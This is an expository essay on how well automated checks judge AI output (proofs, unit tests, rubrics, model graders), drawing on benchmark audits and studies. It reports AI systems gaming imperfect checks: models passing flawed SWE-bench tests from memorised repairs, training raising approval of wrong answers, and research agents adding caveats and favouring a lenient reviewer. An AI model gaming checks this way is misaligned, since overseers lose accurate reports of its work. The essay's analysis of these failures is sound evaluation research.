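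Passing the check guarantees that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but the statement may not match what mathematicians meant. For example, one can prove that every even prime number greater than two is a perfect square, because no even primes greater than two exist. A mistake in a complicated definition can make a theorem vacuous in the same way and be much harder to notice. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's explanation that people prepared the manuscripts with the model, which then formalized each argument in Lean. Readers still have to compare the formal statements with the original problems, though this is far less work than checking all 249 pages of the manuscript.

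A proof also cannot show that a result was worth proving. According to Quartz, each of the ten problems in the August release had been open for at least ten years, so mathematicians had presumably thought them worth solving. But a system that chose its own theorems could prove many that interest nobody, and Lean would still accept the proofs.

A *unit test* runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. For example, a developer could test prescribing software on 50 invented patients. Software that passed would give the expected prescriptions for those 50 and would be more likely to prescribe well for similar patients. The tests would not cover any kind of patient the developer did not think of, or qualities that don't show in the output, such as whether colleagues can understand the code.

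A *scored rubric* lists what a good answer should contain and what it should avoid, with points for each item. HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 health conversations, uses rubrics written by physicians. One gives an answer seven points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections. Another deducts eight for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. If the grader reads the answer correctly, passing guarantees that it has the listed merits and lacks the listed faults. A rubric is one of Alexander's finite lists of misfits, so it leaves out whatever its writers did not foresee.

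Finally, a developer can ask a language model whether an answer is good, or which of two answers is better. The model can detect faults that nobody listed in advance. However, its approval does not guarantee that the answer is good, and another model or different instructions may produce a different verdict. Scoring by rubric often has the same weakness, because a language model usually decides whether an answer meets each criterion.

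One could prove that the software never proposes trimethoprim when a patient's record lists methotrexate. The proof would cover every possible record, but the woman with the bladder infection would still receive the dangerous prescription because her record omits methotrexate. A rubric that awarded points for asking about medicines from other clinics would help her more, although it guarantees much less.

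### What an imperfect check lets through

Suppose a system produces 1,000 suggestions, of which 100 fit, and a check passes 95% of those that fit and 10% of the rest. It passes 95 suggestions that fit and 90 that don't, so only about 51% of the suggestions it passes are ones that fit.

This check tells good suggestions from bad far better than most people in the experiments did. Its d′ is about 2.9, compared with 0.3 or 0.4 for the people judging used cars. It lets through almost as many bad suggestions as good ones because the bad ones outnumber the good ones nine to one. If half of the 1,000 suggestions had fitted, about 90% of those that passed would have fitted.

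Even in the first case, the check would be useful as a filter. An expert would have to read 185 suggestions instead of 1,000, and would miss only five good ones. A second check with the same error rates would raise the share of passed suggestions that fit to about 91%, if the two checks' errors were independent. If both lacked the same fact about the patients, the second might pass the same 90 bad suggestions.

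The calculation assumes that nobody has tried to pass the check. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. People now usually state *Goodhart's law* more broadly, saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Repeated attempts are the simplest way for this to happen. Suppose a system always produces a fitting answer on 100 of 1,000 tasks and never does on the other 900. On each task, it keeps trying until an answer passes the check or it reaches its limit on attempts. The check has the same error rates as before, and each wrong answer has an independent 10% chance of passing.

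| Attempts allowed per task | Tasks with an answer that passes | Of these, tasks with an answer that fits | Share that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 185 | 95 | 51% |
| 3 | 344 | 100 | 29% |
| 10 | 686 | 100 | 15% |

With ten attempts, the pass rate rises from 18.5% to 68.6%, but the system has solved only five more tasks. If the check always passed the same wrong answers, further attempts would inflate the pass rate less, because the system would have to find those particular answers.

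Whenever a wrong answer passes the check, training makes similar answers more likely, so the share of wrong answers that pass can rise well above 10%. The hurried raters, for example, approved more wrong answers after a model had trained on human approval. This can happen without anyone intending it, and without the system understanding that it is exploiting a flaw.

Training against a check can also make a system better at the task. If the system in the table learned to solve 500 of the 1,000 tasks, about 90% of its passing first attempts would fit. We therefore can't tell from Goodhart's law whether a particular system has improved. To find out, we have to compare its passing answers with a better standard than the check.

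### Flawed tests for code

Programmers have made such comparisons for SWE-bench Verified, which AI developers widely use to test systems that write code. It has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, a system receives a description of a fault and the code from before the repair. Some hidden tests should fail before a correct repair and pass after it, while others should pass both times. When OpenAI introduced the benchmark in 2024, it took passing the first set to mean that the change had solved the problem, and passing the second to mean that it had broken nothing unrelated. Three software engineers had independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems to remove faulty ones.

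The screening did not remove every flawed problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. OpenAI chose these problems because a model had struggled with them, so the rate is probably lower among the other 362. Even if those were all sound, about 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems would be flawed.

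In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct repair did not need. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name the problem description never mentioned. A programmer who fixed the fault but called the function something else would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had repaired three, so systems often fixed the described fault and failed because of the other two.

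Some systems solved problems whose tests should have been almost impossible to pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them, including one whose tests required an "edit_only" option that the description did not call for. The model's written reasoning included a recollection of the release notes that had introduced the option. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original repair or details of the description for at least some problems, so their training data had evidently included that material. A system could therefore pass by reproducing the published repair from memory.

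OpenAI recommended that developers use SWE-bench Pro instead, then audited that benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the 731. Human engineers judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

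The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks were broken, a system that passed 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks had tests that checked too little, so an incomplete repair could pass. This was the engineers' most common label for the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, but the agents' label in only 4.1%. The automatic audit was therefore weakest at finding flaws that make a system look better than it is.

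### Would the maintainers accept the code?

The audits mostly found tests that rejected good code. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has looked for the opposite error, where tests pass code that people would reject.

In METR's *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two open-source projects and passed the tests 38% of the time. The researchers read 15 of its submissions and thought that none was ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had formatting problems, three had poor documentation, and one did not do its main job correctly. The submissions that passed were still useful, since the researchers estimated that a person could repair one in 26 minutes on average, while the tasks had originally taken people 1.3 hours on average.

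Four submissions are too few for a reliable rate, and METR's researchers did not maintain either project. METR (2026) therefore recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 AI-written code changes without being told whether a person or an AI had written them. The maintainers would not have merged about half of the changes that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for inconsistency in their decisions. The Decoder stresses that many of the rejected changes failed to fix the original problem, so the maintainers' objections were not just about style.

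The maintainers' reasons for rejecting code also show how its faults can change as systems get better at passing tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also rejected more of its passing changes because the code did not do its main job. Goodhart's law would predict this, although METR did not test the cause. The next two models fit this pattern less well. Claude 4 Opus failed the tests less often and produced more changes whose only fault was poor code quality, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet mainly improved code quality. METR found weak evidence that the tests exaggerated the rate of progress. When it counted only models that had been the best available at their release, the apparent exaggeration could easily have been chance.

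The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so the share of rejected changes may be different now. The systems also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a change after hearing the maintainer's objections. METR says better instructions would probably fix many of the quality problems. The result is therefore better evidence of how well a passing test predicts that a maintainer would accept a change than of what AI systems can do.

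### Grading answers that have no test

Most professional work doesn't come with unit tests. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collects tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal document or planning a factory layout. Experts compared AI systems' work with a professional's without being told which was which, taking over an hour per comparison on average. OpenAI also built an automatic grader, based on GPT-5, for 220 of the tasks.

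The grader agreed with a human expert 65.7% of the time, and two experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. Two raters choosing at random would agree about half the time, ignoring ties. The grader therefore predicted an expert's opinion almost as well as another expert did, though neither predicted it very well.

The automatic grader agreed with experts less on work by OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues point to evidence that language models often favour their own answers. They left out tasks that require extensive tacit knowledge or communication between people, and their instructions gave the full context of each task, so the grader has not been tested on work where an important fact is missing.

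Physician-written rubrics divide the grader's job into smaller questions, such as whether an answer mentions a particular warning sign. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, checked how well GPT-4.1 applies HealthBench's rubrics, using 3,000 examples that physicians had graded. They measured agreement with macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to the criteria an answer meets and those it misses, and equals 1 when two graders always agree. GPT-4.1's agreement with physicians was 0.707, slightly higher than the physicians' agreement with one another (0.681).

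Agnoli and colleagues then used GPT-4.1 to grade the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results. The overviews earned 38.2% of the available points. They scored 54.2% on accuracy but only 21.6% on completeness, which includes important steps and warning signs. Where the physicians had listed a specific false or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of the overviews made it. The method cannot count harmful claims that the physicians did not foresee.

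The researchers also checked whether the pages an overview cited supported its statements. They estimate that the pages supported 56.7% of the cited statements. But overviews with better-supported statements were no more accurate by the physicians' rubrics, so a company that improved its citations might not give better medical answers.

High agreement on individual criteria does not show that the physicians chose the right criteria. *GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival benchmark, criticizes HealthBench for giving no clear reason for weighting one item above another. It generates its own rubrics from medical guidelines instead. This should make them more consistent, but the trimethoprim prescription also came from a guideline.

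Writing criteria more carefully helps. *ExecRubrics* (2026) cites earlier research in which raters interpreted vague criteria inconsistently or fell back on their overall impression. *RubricsTree* (2026) replaced general principles for judging health advice with a tree of yes-or-no questions. Agreement with a panel of six experts rose from 0.431 to 0.787, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

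Studies of law exams have reached similar conclusions. In *GradeLegal* (2026), GPT-5 agreed with expert graders of German public-law exams as closely as human graders agreed with each other, once it had a sample solution and a rubric. Earlier studies the paper cites found almost no agreement in criminal law. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026), a survey, concludes that a rubric written for the task does the most to make an automatic grader agree with people. It also argues that a grader should be able to justify each mark by a stated standard, not just agree with people.

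An automatic grader may be less reliable on AI-written work, which is what developers most want it to judge. *BenGER* (2026) tested whether GPT-5.4-mini could replace a human reviewer of German legal answers. The model passed the test on answers written by people but failed on those written by language models. Its scores for whether the result was correct had a correlation with human scores of 0.76 on the human-written answers and 0.62 on the AI-written ones. There were too few human reviewers to be sure of the difference, but the GDPval grader also did worse on some AI-written work. A hospital or law school that tests a grader only on human-written answers could miss this problem.

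### Two papers that their judges rejected

Research is harder to reduce to a rubric, because a paper can meet every formal requirement and still not answer an interesting question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished, human-written papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from a model's usual data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, and computing credits for experiments.

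The agents handled the engineering well. They repaired faults in their computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers, and needed people's help mainly with logistics and one software fault. But reviewers who had written the original papers scored the agents' papers two and one out of six, criticising poorly justified experiments and unclear writing. After trying a few signals without success, one agent had concluded that no signal of that kind would work.

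These two reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had spent months on their own answers to the same questions, so they may have been stricter than an ordinary reviewer. Two papers are also a very small sample. Still, both reviewers were confident in their scores, and a further run with GPT-5.6 Sol, using different software, had nearly all the same failings. Both papers also ran over the conference's nine-page limit, which is one of the easiest rules to check automatically.

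The agents had automatic reviewers but did not use them well. An AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The experts considered a few of these objections fatal, but the AI reviews listed them among many minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments. They also relied too heavily on one lenient outside reviewing tool that had recommended accepting early drafts. Picking the most generous verdict from several reviewers is another way to exploit an imperfect check.

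Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could speed up research, because developers could train systems against its verdicts. Their experiment cannot show that such a reviewer exists, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have had a perfect record. Testing whether a reviewer can tell good papers from bad ones would require good papers as well.

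### Are people a better standard?

A defender of automatic checks can reply that human acceptance is itself unreliable. METR gave its maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only about 68%. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS sent some papers to two separate committees. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process. A check that disagrees with one maintainer or one committee may therefore be right.

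This objection is sound, but correcting for it doesn't necessarily favour the check. METR divided the acceptance rate for AI-written code by the 68% rate for merged human code, so a rate of 34% would become 50%. This allows for maintainers mistakenly rejecting good code, but not for them accepting bad code. If they accepted 68% of good changes and 10% of bad ones, an acceptance rate of 34% would mean only about 41% of changes were good.

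People's mistakes also do less damage if they are independent. If three experts are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority will be right about 90% of the time. Asking the same model three times helps much less if it makes the same mistake each time, and a system trained against the model can learn to exploit that mistake. Experts can share a blind spot too, and a panel of them costs far more than asking a model.

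Automatic checks can be improved. When programmers find a fault that their tests missed, they usually add a test for it, which every later version of the program has to pass. Several of the faults METR found in 2025 would be easy to check for automatically, since programs already exist that enforce formatting and measure how much of the code the tests cover. OpenAI says that AI models now make it easier to find flawed tests. But each correction gives systems a new target to train against, and a large expert review did not remove the flaws from SWE-bench Verified. Its recommended replacement was broken in many places too.

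Adding checks as faults appear works best when the check has access to everything relevant, the same faults recur, and people discover them quickly and easily. Much software development meets these conditions. Developers can usually reproduce a crash, and one new test can prevent the same failure for every user. Calculations, file conversions and dose limits are similar. The approach works less well for code that must be easy to change in five years, because nobody can test that today.

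A list of past faults works badly as a check where unusual circumstances differ from case to case, as they do among the practice's patients. Faults in prescribing also come to light through harm to patients, which doctors may not connect with the prescription. In research, the standard changes as the field advances. A result that would have been original last year may not be now, so a list of faults in past papers cannot establish that a new question is worth asking.

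An organisation can measure how well its check works by asking experts to judge a random sample of what passes. A sample of about 100 is enough to estimate, to within roughly ten percentage points, what share fits. The experts need time to read carefully, and the reviewers at the company with 802 developers seem to have lost that time as AI wrote more of the code. Sampling is also a poor way to find rare dangers. Of the 10,000 women with identical records, five take methotrexate, and a random sample of 100 has about a 95% chance of missing all five.
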